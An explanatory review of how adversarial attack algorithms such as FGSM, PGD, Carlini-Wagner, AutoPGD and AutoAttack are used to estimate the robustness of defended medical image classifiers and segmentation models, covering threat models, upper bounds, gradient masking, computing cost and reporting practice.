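# Attack algorithms as robustness measures for medical image defences: DAG, GAP, AutoPGD, HopSkipJumpAttack and related tests

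## What does it mean to measure robustness with an attack?

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In image classification, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Models that read medical images are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained separate classifiers for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. Their accuracies on unaltered test images were 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, respectively. An attack algorithm that changed each pixel value by at most 0.02 on the model's input scale reduced all three accuracies to 0%.

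Researchers have since proposed many defences for medical models. To show that a defence works, they usually run published attack algorithms against the defended model and report how often it still gives the right answer. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists eight attacks used this way, including Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), AutoPGD and HopSkipJumpAttack. The measured robustness therefore depends on the attack as well as on the model.

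### Threat model, budget and robust accuracy

Let x be an image, y its true label and c(x) the label that the model assigns. An adversarial example is an image x + δ for which

c(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size in some norm, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual norms. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an L∞ budget, every pixel may change by up to ε. The value of ε depends on the pixel scale, so a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1.

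The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong answer (a targeted attack), such as "benign" for a malignant lesion. Capabilities cover what the attacker may change and by how much, and knowledge covers what the attacker can see of the model. Without these limits, no experiment could refute a claim of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim, which is 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of up to 0.031 against an attacker with full access.

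Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which c(x + δ) = y for *every* δ within the budget. Since the budget includes δ = 0, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Checking every image within the budget is difficult because there are so many. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. With a budget of 1/255 on 8-bit images, most of those values can stay the same, rise by one or fall by one. This gives up to 3 to the power of 150,528 candidate images, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that exact checking is intractable in general. Evaluators therefore run a search instead.

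### Why the result is an upper bound

An attack tries some of the permitted changes to an image and keeps the most damaging one it finds. A robust image counts as correct under every attack. An image that has an adversarial example also counts as correct if the attack fails to find it. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy, and usually higher. A stronger attack finds more of these adversarial examples, which brings the measured accuracy closer to robust accuracy.

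A successful attack therefore shows that the model can be fooled on that image, but a failed one leaves the question open. For this reason, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper on text models, recommends that authors report failed attacks together with the search procedure used.

Defensive distillation shows how loose the bound can be. This defence trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three stronger attacks and found adversarial examples against the same defence for 100% of the images they tried.

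Certified defences provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. They come with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the output on certain images, and the lower bound is the share of images that are both certified and correctly classified. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts this verified accuracy with empirical accuracy, which holds only for the attacks the evaluator tried. Proofs are hard to obtain, though, and often need a network designed for the purpose. Nearly all the evaluations in Dong and colleagues' table of medical defences use attacks, so the numbers in that literature are mostly upper bounds with no lower bound beside them.

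### An example with 100 images

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. At a fixed budget, attack A makes the model misclassify 40 of those 90 images, and attack B 35. Both attacks succeed on 25 of the images.

| Images | Number | Correct after A | Correct after B | Correct after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken by A and by B | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
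| Broken by A only | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Broken by B only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken by neither | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 55 | 40 |

Together, the two attacks found adversarial examples for 50 different images, and only 40 remain correct. This figure comes from the union of the attacks, which counts an image as broken if any attack breaks it. A paper that gives one figure per attack would report 50% and 55%, and a reader would take 50% as the robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend the union over the per-attack figures. The evaluator takes the worst result for each image and then averages, instead of averaging for each attack and then picking the lowest average.

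The 40% is an upper bound, since a third attack might break more images. If a proof showed that 22 of the images were robust, robust accuracy would lie between 22% and 40%. How much a further attack lowers the upper bound depends on how much its search differs from those of the earlier attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that the Basic Iterative Method and projected gradient descent, which often appear side by side in medical papers, are nearly identical apart from a random first step.

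### How the standard attacks search

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the model's loss L, the number that training tries to make small, as a linear function near the image: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Under an L∞ budget each pixel can be chosen separately, and the sum g·δ is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

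x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The method works because small changes to many pixels add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this step shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly for logistic regression, but its straight-line approximation can fail over a distance of ε for a deep network. Dong and colleagues used FGSM to attack an undefended network on a four-grade retinopathy task and measured 9.2% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, but 20.4% at 8/255. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The measured accuracy rose because the longer step overshot, and a multi-step attack at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

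That multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ).

The projection Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit. The search often starts at a random point within the budget, and the evaluator may restart it from several such points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) used 1,000 restarts to compute upper bounds for models that already had proven lower bounds.

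*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same model scores lower when the attack searches more. Its defended classifier of handwritten digits was 98.8% accurate on clean images and 95.6% accurate under FGSM. PGD lowered its accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the defended model's accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

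Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that the search might have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

More steps do not always make an attack stronger. Doldo and colleagues found that when PGD with a fixed step size fails to break an image, it often returns to a point it has already visited and then repeats the same cycle. Their version stops when this happens and gives the same result as the full run. Once the cycle starts, more steps cannot find anything new, but this does not prove that the image is robust, because another starting point or loss may still succeed. AutoPGD, covered in a later section, adjusts the step size during the run.

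The third standard attack changes the loss. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, Zᵢ for each class i before it converts the scores to probabilities. To push an image towards a target class t, Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The first term keeps the change small in the L2 norm. The second term falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and κ sets how far the target must lead before the term stops falling. For an untargeted attack, f instead measures how far the true class's logit exceeds the highest other logit. The attack searches for the smallest constant c that still produces an error.

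Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found that the best gave distortions about three times smaller than the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did badly. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and large near the adversarial one, so no single c balances the two terms throughout the optimization.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed budget; it searches for the smallest change to the input that causes an error. Mądry and colleagues used the same loss inside PGD, with a fixed ε, and also labelled the result "CW". In a results table, "CW" can therefore mean either procedure.

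### What the attacker can read

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are white-box attacks, which need the model's parameters and gradients. A score-based attack uses only the model's output scores. It queries the model with many slightly different images, for example to estimate the gradient from differences in the scores. A decision-based attack uses only the final label and typically moves along the boundary between two classes. Attacks without access to gradients can need more than 100,000 queries per image.

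A transferred attack needs no queries to the target model, because the attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and applies it unchanged to the target. Finlayson and colleagues did this with independently trained copies of their networks, and accuracy was 0.01% on retinal images, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. The white-box result for the same skin classifier was 0%, so the 37.9% is not evidence of partial robustness.

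Finlayson and colleagues call their transferred attacks "black box", but Dong and colleagues call such attacks "no-box" and use "black-box" only for attacks that query the model's outputs.

### Defences and gradient masking

Dong and colleagues sort medical defences into five kinds.

- Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly.
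- Detection tries to recognise adversarial inputs and reject them before diagnosis.
- Pre-processing cleans the image, for example by denoising or compression, before an unchanged model reads it.
- Feature enhancement alters the network's layers or internal representations so that small changes to the input disturb them less.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another in the hope that the second will be more robust.

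Any of these can raise the score without removing the adversarial examples. In gradient masking, a defence makes gradients useless to the attack, for example through a processing step with no usable derivative, but damaging changes still exist within the budget. The standard warning sign is a score-based attack that beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information.

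When a score-based attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack, the cause may be masked gradients or a badly tuned white-box attack. On the two-class version of the retinopathy task, at a budget of 1/255, Dong and colleagues measured 21.3% accuracy under white-box PGD and 13.3% under Square Attack, a score-based method. The network had no defence that could mask its gradients, so the gap probably reflects a weak PGD search. PGD's step size was also 1/255, so every step could cross the whole distance from the original image to the limit, and PGD ran for only 23 seconds, compared with 548 for Square Attack. When a defence does mask gradients, evaluators use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence.

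### Three kinds of score

Accuracy at a fixed budget is the score used so far: the share of all test images still classified correctly after the attack.

Attack success rate instead counts the model's failures, and papers use different denominators. In the example with 100 images, attack A succeeded on 40 of the 90 images the model had classified correctly before the attack, a rate of 44%. Divided by all 100 images, the rate is 40%, and if the ten initial errors count as successes, it is 50%. In the PGD result above, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 21.3%. Dong and colleagues also report this as a 70.1% decrease relative to clean accuracy, and counting every wrong answer as a success would give 78.7%.

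Minimum distortion is the smallest change that alters the model's decision on an image. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, as with robust accuracy, because the search may miss a smaller change. Minimum distortion is the natural score for attacks without a budget, such as the original Carlini-Wagner attack. These attacks should succeed on every image if the change can be large enough, so Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the mean or median distance instead of the success rate.

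Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose minimum distortion exceeds ε. An evaluator who has estimated this distortion for every image can therefore estimate robust accuracy at any budget in the same norm. The median alone is not enough, because if the median distortion over the whole test set is 3/255, accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere from zero to one half.

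## Why do medical defence papers use the attacks they use?

In their survey, Dong and colleagues name eight attacks that "serve as robustness evaluation metrics" for medical defences. Strictly, the metric is the accuracy, or other score, that remains after the attack. They list only methods that the survey had not already introduced in its chapter on attacks, so the list leaves out more common tests such as FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

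| Attack | What it is | Medical defence studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) | An attack on segmentation and object detection | Park 2020, Le 2022 |
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) | A trained network that outputs the change | Xu 2021 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA) | A relative of PGD | Rao 2020 |
| Diverse Inputs I-FGSM (DII-FGSM) | Multi-step FGSM on randomly transformed copies of the image | Rao 2020 |
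| HopSkipJumpAttack | A decision-based attack | Yang 2022 |
| AutoPGD | PGD with an automatic step size | Almalik 2022 |
| SPSA | A score-based attack that estimates the gradient | Taghanaki 2019, Wang 2023 |
| Stabilized Medical Attack (SMA) | An attack made for medical images | Pandey 2022 |

The two versions of the survey differ on the last entry. The earlier version, *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), lists FGSM, PGD and SMA for Pandey's study, but the 2024 version replaces SMA with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The earlier entry is correct. In the abstract of *Adversarially Robust Prototypical Few-shot Segmentation with Neural-ODEs* (2022), Pandey, Vardhan and colleagues name FGSM, PGD and SMIA, which is another abbreviation for the same medical attack. The list of eight also changed between versions, with SPSA replacing the One-Pixel Attack.

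### How often each attack appears

The 2023 version of the survey has a table of 64 medical defence studies published from 2018 to 2022, in which some attacks appear far more often than others.

| Attack | Studies out of 64 |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 40 |
| PGD | 34 |
| Basic Iterative Method, also called I-FGSM | 21 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 11 |
| DeepFool | 4 |
| AutoAttack | 2 |
| Square Attack | 2 |
| DAG | 2 |
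| GAP, DAA, DII-FGSM, HopSkipJumpAttack, AutoPGD, SPSA, SMA | 1 each |

Fifty of the 64 studies used FGSM, PGD or both. Twenty-nine used only FGSM and its multi-step versions, so a longer list of attacks may add little variety. Seven studies used FGSM alone. Their scores are the hardest to interpret because FGSM's single step can overshoot.

Two of the rare attacks, AutoPGD and DII-FGSM, are a little more common than a count by name shows. AutoPGD is part of the AutoAttack ensemble, so every study that ran AutoAttack also ran AutoPGD. Two other studies list "DI-FGSM", which is probably a shorter name for DII-FGSM.

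The 2024 version adds six studies from 2023 and 2024. At least five of them used PGD and at least three used AutoAttack, which brings AutoAttack to five rows: Daza 2021, Wang 2022, Wang 2023, Dai 2023 and Xiang 2023. The two Wang entries have almost the same title and the same six attacks, and look like the preprint and journal version of one study, so there are probably four separate studies. AutoAttack was becoming more common by 2023, though very few studies had used it before then.

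### Fit to the task and to the model

The survey tabulates which attacks people chose but not why, so the reasons have to be inferred from those choices. One plausible reason is that the task requires a particular attack. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attack on it has to change many labels at once. *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) describes DAG as an attack that optimizes a loss over a set of pixels. Park and colleagues used DAG to test a detector of adversarial brain scans, and Le and colleagues used it to test a denoiser placed in front of segmentation models.

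Of the 18 studies in the 2023 table that include segmentation, 13 used FGSM or PGD, which are simpler, general attacks, and only three used an attack designed for segmentation. The general attacks are easy to adapt to segmentation because they need only a loss and its gradient. Dong and colleagues attacked their own segmentation models with ordinary PGD, replacing the classification loss with one based on pixel labels or on the overlap between regions. Some papers use DAG because it suits segmentation, but the task does not rule out FGSM or PGD.

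The choice of attack matters more when doctors fear an error other than a wrong label. In MRI reconstruction, a model turns raw scanner measurements into an image, and a small lesion may vanish in the process. Cheng and colleagues (2020) searched for small features that disappear in this step. Another group, Chen and colleagues (2020), searched for the most damaging version of a smooth brightness distortion that occurs in real MRI scans. An FGSM score would not measure either effect, although one of the three reconstruction studies in the table used FGSM and the Basic Iterative Method.

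Some evidence suggests that the general attacks are unreliable on medical images. *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* (2021), by Qi, Gong and colleagues, shows a retinal photograph on which FGSM changes the predicted grade but PGD fails, and a CT slice on which only PGD works. On an endoscopy image, neither attack fully defeats the detector. These are single images picked to make the case for the paper's own attack (SMA), so they show that either standard attack can fail, but not how often.

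The choice of attack can also depend on the model. Yang and colleagues (2022) defended networks whose units output only the sign of their input. The derivative of such a unit is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD have no useful gradient to follow. HopSkipJumpAttack, the one attack listed for that study, needs only the predicted label.

This reason for using gradient-free attacks should apply to many more defences than were tested with them. Six of the 64 studies name an attack that uses the model's outputs but not its gradients: one used HopSkipJumpAttack, one SPSA, two Square Attack and two the One-Pixel Attack. Two more ran AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. Pre-processing defences especially need such a test because they can mask gradients, but of the eight studies that use pre-processing, only Wang 2022 lists an attack with a gradient-free component. The table lists attack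 algorithms but not the attacker's access to the model, so the other seven may have checked for gradient masking in ways it doesn't show. Kansal and colleagues (2022), for example, are listed with only FGSM and PGD but evaluated their denoiser in both white-box and black-box settings.

### Convention and ready-made software

A better explanation for why FGSM and PGD dominate is that earlier papers used them. Medical researchers took their first attacks from work on natural images. Paschali and colleagues (2018), who according to Dong and colleagues made the first systematic white-box evaluation of medical imaging models, used FGSM and two other attacks from that work. Once a number of papers report accuracy under PGD, a new paper needs to report it too so that readers can compare the results. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes reporting accuracy under a fixed number of PGD steps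 alongside clean accuracy as the standard way to compare architectures and training methods.

Scores from the same attack are comparable only if the settings also match, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* adds that these evaluations are particularly sensitive to settings and implementation. Dong and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps with a step size of 1/255, while *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) uses 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so their PGD scores are not interchangeable. Dong and colleagues complain that medical studies mostly use customized metrics and settings, and call for a common benchmark modelled on RobustBench, which ranks defences for natural images.

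Differences in attack strength matter more when defences perform similarly. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), a paper on natural images, reports results under 20-step PGD, the Carlini-Wagner loss and AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, its method beats the best competing defence by 0.40, 1.96 and 2.17 percentage points on three datasets. If two papers had measured these defences with PGD attacks of different strength, the difference between the attacks could easily have affected the results more than the difference between the defences.

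Software makes the conventional attacks easy to use. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library that began at IBM, provides FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack through a common interface, so a researcher can run all three with little extra code. AutoAttack also has an official public implementation. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which is not a medical paper, uses that implementation and adapts an open repository for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

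Availability cannot be the whole explanation, because the same toolbox contains HopSkipJumpAttack and AutoPGD. Of the 38 studies in the 2023 table that date from 2021 or 2022, 26 used FGSM, but only one used HopSkipJumpAttack and one listed AutoPGD by name. Two used AutoAttack, although it should be especially convenient for researchers who do not specialize in attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied set of attacks. A medical group that runs it does not have to choose a step size, which is a common source of error in PGD tests.

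### Computing cost

Dong and colleagues measured how long each attack takes against a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on one Nvidia A100 processor.

| Attack | Retinal images (Messidor) | Skin images (ISIC) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.6 s | 1.9 s |
| PGD | 22.6 s | 40.3 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 33.7 s | 61.0 s |
| SMA | 35.8 s | 69.5 s |
| Square Attack | 548.1 s | 1,769.3 s |
| AutoAttack | 738.6 s | 1,464.0 s |

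AutoAttack took about 33 times as long as PGD and more than 1,200 times as long as FGSM on the retinal images. FGSM needs one gradient per image and 20-step PGD needs 20, while Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, needs many queries.

On the skin images, AutoAttack was faster than Square Attack, even though it includes Square Attack as one of its four parts. This is probably because AutoAttack runs its later attacks only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The earlier attacks break nearly all of an undefended model's images, leaving few for the later ones. More images survive when the model has a good defence, so the test takes longer. The times in the table may therefore be too low for the models that defence papers evaluate.

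Even so, a single AutoAttack run is short compared with training. Adversarial training on the retinal images took 53.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data), and Dong and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, or about 89 minutes. A 12-minute AutoAttack run adds roughly 14% to that, so computing time is a weak reason to stop at FGSM when the dataset and classifier are small.

Computing time adds up because each attack is run many times. Dong and colleagues compared six training methods on two versions of the retinal task at four budgets, which makes 48 evaluations. At the measured speeds, these would take about half a minute with FGSM, 18 minutes with PGD and 10 hours with AutoAttack. Larger models and test sets would take longer. Attacking segmentation models is also slower. On the skin images, PGD took about 79 seconds against a segmentation model, twice as long as against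 the classifier.

Authors can save time by testing fewer images instead of using a weaker attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, and the 2026 paper on medical image tokenizers reports its defence results on 128 per dataset. Testing fewer images increases sampling error. If a model gets 50% of 128 images right, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for 1,024 images. This error is usually easier to handle than the error from a weak attack, because the reader can calculate its size from the number of images.

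### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent medical papers still often choose PGD. The tokenizer paper, from November 2026, studies networks that convert a scan into a sequence of discrete codes. It defends them by further training on stored adversarial examples, and it specifies PGD at five budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) proposes a new attack that uses an image generator and compares it with PGD. Its defence retrains the classifier on images made by the new attack, with the stated aim of resisting the same kind of change, so success would be weak evidence of robustness to anything else.

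Some medical work also uses AutoAttack. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies it at a budget of 4/255 to five biomedical datasets. Adversarially trained models had balanced accuracies (the average of per-class accuracies) of 73% to 84% on clean images and 57% to 74% under attack. Models that relied on features easily altered by small changes fell to 0%.

The field still has no agreed set of tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) argues that nobody had systematically compared architectures on a realistic medical task with a unified, gold-standard set of attacks. This overstates the gap somewhat, since Dong and colleagues had already run AutoAttack on three architectures in 2024. But their benchmark covers adversarial training, and researchers who propose other kinds of defence still have to assemble their own tests.

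The choice of attack can determine whether a defence appears to work. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) tests three defences (denoising, randomized pre-processing and combining several randomized predictions) against two black-box attacks. One attack alters the image's pixels directly, and the other alters its frequency components. Against the pixel attack, all three defences significantly improved the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true nodule, by 0.08 to 0.10. None improved it significantly against the frequency attack.

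## How do AutoPGD and AutoAttack test a classifier?

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoPGD and the AutoAttack ensemble because ordinary PGD can greatly overestimate robustness. They traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They tested their attacks on natural images and handwritten digits with at least ten classes. Many medical tasks have only two classes, and part of AutoAttack does not work on them.

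### How AutoPGD chooses its steps

The user gives AutoPGD a perturbation budget ε and a number of iterations. The initial step size η is 2ε, which under an L∞ budget can move a pixel from one limit to the other. The attack starts with long steps so that it can explore the whole permitted region, then takes shorter steps to refine the best point it has found.

Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step of size η from the current point xᵗ to a new point z. AutoPGD then combines this step with the previous movement:

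xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 · (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) ).

The second term in the bracket is three quarters of the new step. The last term, called momentum, is a quarter of the previous movement, and it makes the search less likely to jump back and forth while the steps are long.

At certain checkpoints, AutoPGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 iterations, they come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. AutoPGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

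- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer of the 22.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition helps the search escape cycles like those Doldo and colleagues found in PGD. After halving the step, AutoPGD restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints, η falls from 2ε to ε/64, or from 16/255 to 0.125/255 for a budget of 8/255.

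The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, so a longer run also explores for longer. Croce and Hein found that in longer runs the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. PGD with momentum and a fixed step levelled off at a lower loss at every step size they tested.

Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, AutoPGD beat all six on 32 models. Average accuracy was 54.84% under the best single version of PGD and 54.00% under AutoPGD. Replacing cross-entropy with their new loss in AutoPGD reduced the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered far more on these models than the automatic step size.

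The number of iterations also differs between programs. AutoAttack uses 100, but Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, runs AutoPGD for 10 by default. With so few iterations, the first checkpoint comes after two and another follows every iteration, which leaves almost no time for exploration. "AutoPGD" in a results table can therefore refer to a much shorter search than the one Croce and Hein tested.

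### Why the cross-entropy gradient can vanish

Let zᵢ be the logit for class i, pᵢ its probability and y the true class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ ∇zᵢ.

When the model is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the weights in this formula are close to 0. A model can reach this state without becoming more robust, because multiplying all its logits by the same number greater than 1 raises its confidence but leaves every decision unchanged.

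The table shows this for an image with four possible classes, the first of which is correct. The last column gives the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), Croce and Hein's new loss.

| Logits | 1 − p_y | Cross-entropy gradient in single precision | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.17 | Usable | −0.667 |
| 40, 20, 10, 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | Partly lost | −0.667 |
| 400, 200, 100, 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | Exactly zero | −0.667 |

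Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. In the last row, every weight in the gradient therefore rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move the image. In the middle row, p_y already rounds to 1, which removes the part of the gradient that lowers the true class's logit.

One of the defended models in Croce and Hein's test had this problem. It classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. AutoPGD reduced this only to 79.67% with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with the targeted form of DLR. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

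### The Difference of Logits Ratio loss

The DLR loss is

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ ),

where z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the first row of the table, this gives −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.667. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number a multiplies both differences by a, which then cancels. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither difference. The loss is between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when the model makes an error.

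The numerator of the DLR loss is the Carlini-Wagner loss, which, unlike DLR, changes when the logits are rescaled. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the Carlini-Wagner loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

A targeted attack needs a different formula. If t is the target class, the loss is

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2 ).

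The denominator now includes the fourth-highest logit. With the original denominator, the loss for an attack targeting the third-ranked class would stay at −1 while the model classified the image correctly, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The standard version runs these attacks in order:

1. AutoPGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
2. AutoPGD with targeted DLR, run separately against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
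3. The targeted version of Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), against the same number of classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error. At each iteration, it approximates the boundary between the true class and the target class with a flat surface and moves the image slightly past the nearest point on that surface. When it finds an error, it moves back towards the original image to search for a smaller change. The image counts as broken if the final change is within ε.

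Square Attack, the score-based part of the ensemble, changes the pixels in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares become smaller as the search continues.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, *Less Is More?*, 2025). The final score is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under all four attacks.

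A defence from 2020 shows why such different attacks are useful. It makes the classifier's output jump as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%, and FAB did not reduce it. AutoPGD reduced it to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four attacks together to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so the AutoAttack score for this model was probably about ten points too high.

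### The 2020 test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than the original papers reported. For the exception, the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those.

They also tested nine randomized models with a modified ensemble. It averaged the gradient over 20 calculations at each step and left out FAB, because the points FAB finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can reverse the misclassification. All nine models were less accurate under this attack than reported, seven of them by more than 10 percentage points.

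One of the 49 models came from a 2019 paper by Taghanaki and colleagues, probably the same study that Dong and colleagues list as a medical defence tested with SPSA. The model's reported robust accuracy on handwritten digits was 64.25%. AutoPGD reduced this to 30.50% with cross-entropy loss and to zero with targeted DLR loss. These results are a good reason to retest the medical version, although they do not measure its robustness.

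AutoAttack estimated another model's robust accuracy to within 0.64 percentage points. The model kept 93.96% accuracy on handwritten digits under attack, and a mathematical proof gave a lower bound of 93.32%, so the true value must lie between the two.

Targeted DLR, which cannot be used on two-class medical tasks, was the most reliable of the four attacks. A model's accuracy under targeted DLR was always less than 12 points higher than under the best attack on that model. For the other three attacks, the largest gap was 89 points for AutoPGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

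### How researchers regard AutoAttack now

AutoAttack is still the usual reference test for image classifiers. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

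*Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing tool, is more cautious and describes reliable evaluation as contested. It cites work showing that even TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some training settings. It also cites evidence that tests of diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input, have overestimated robustness because they used faulty gradients and only one purification run per image.

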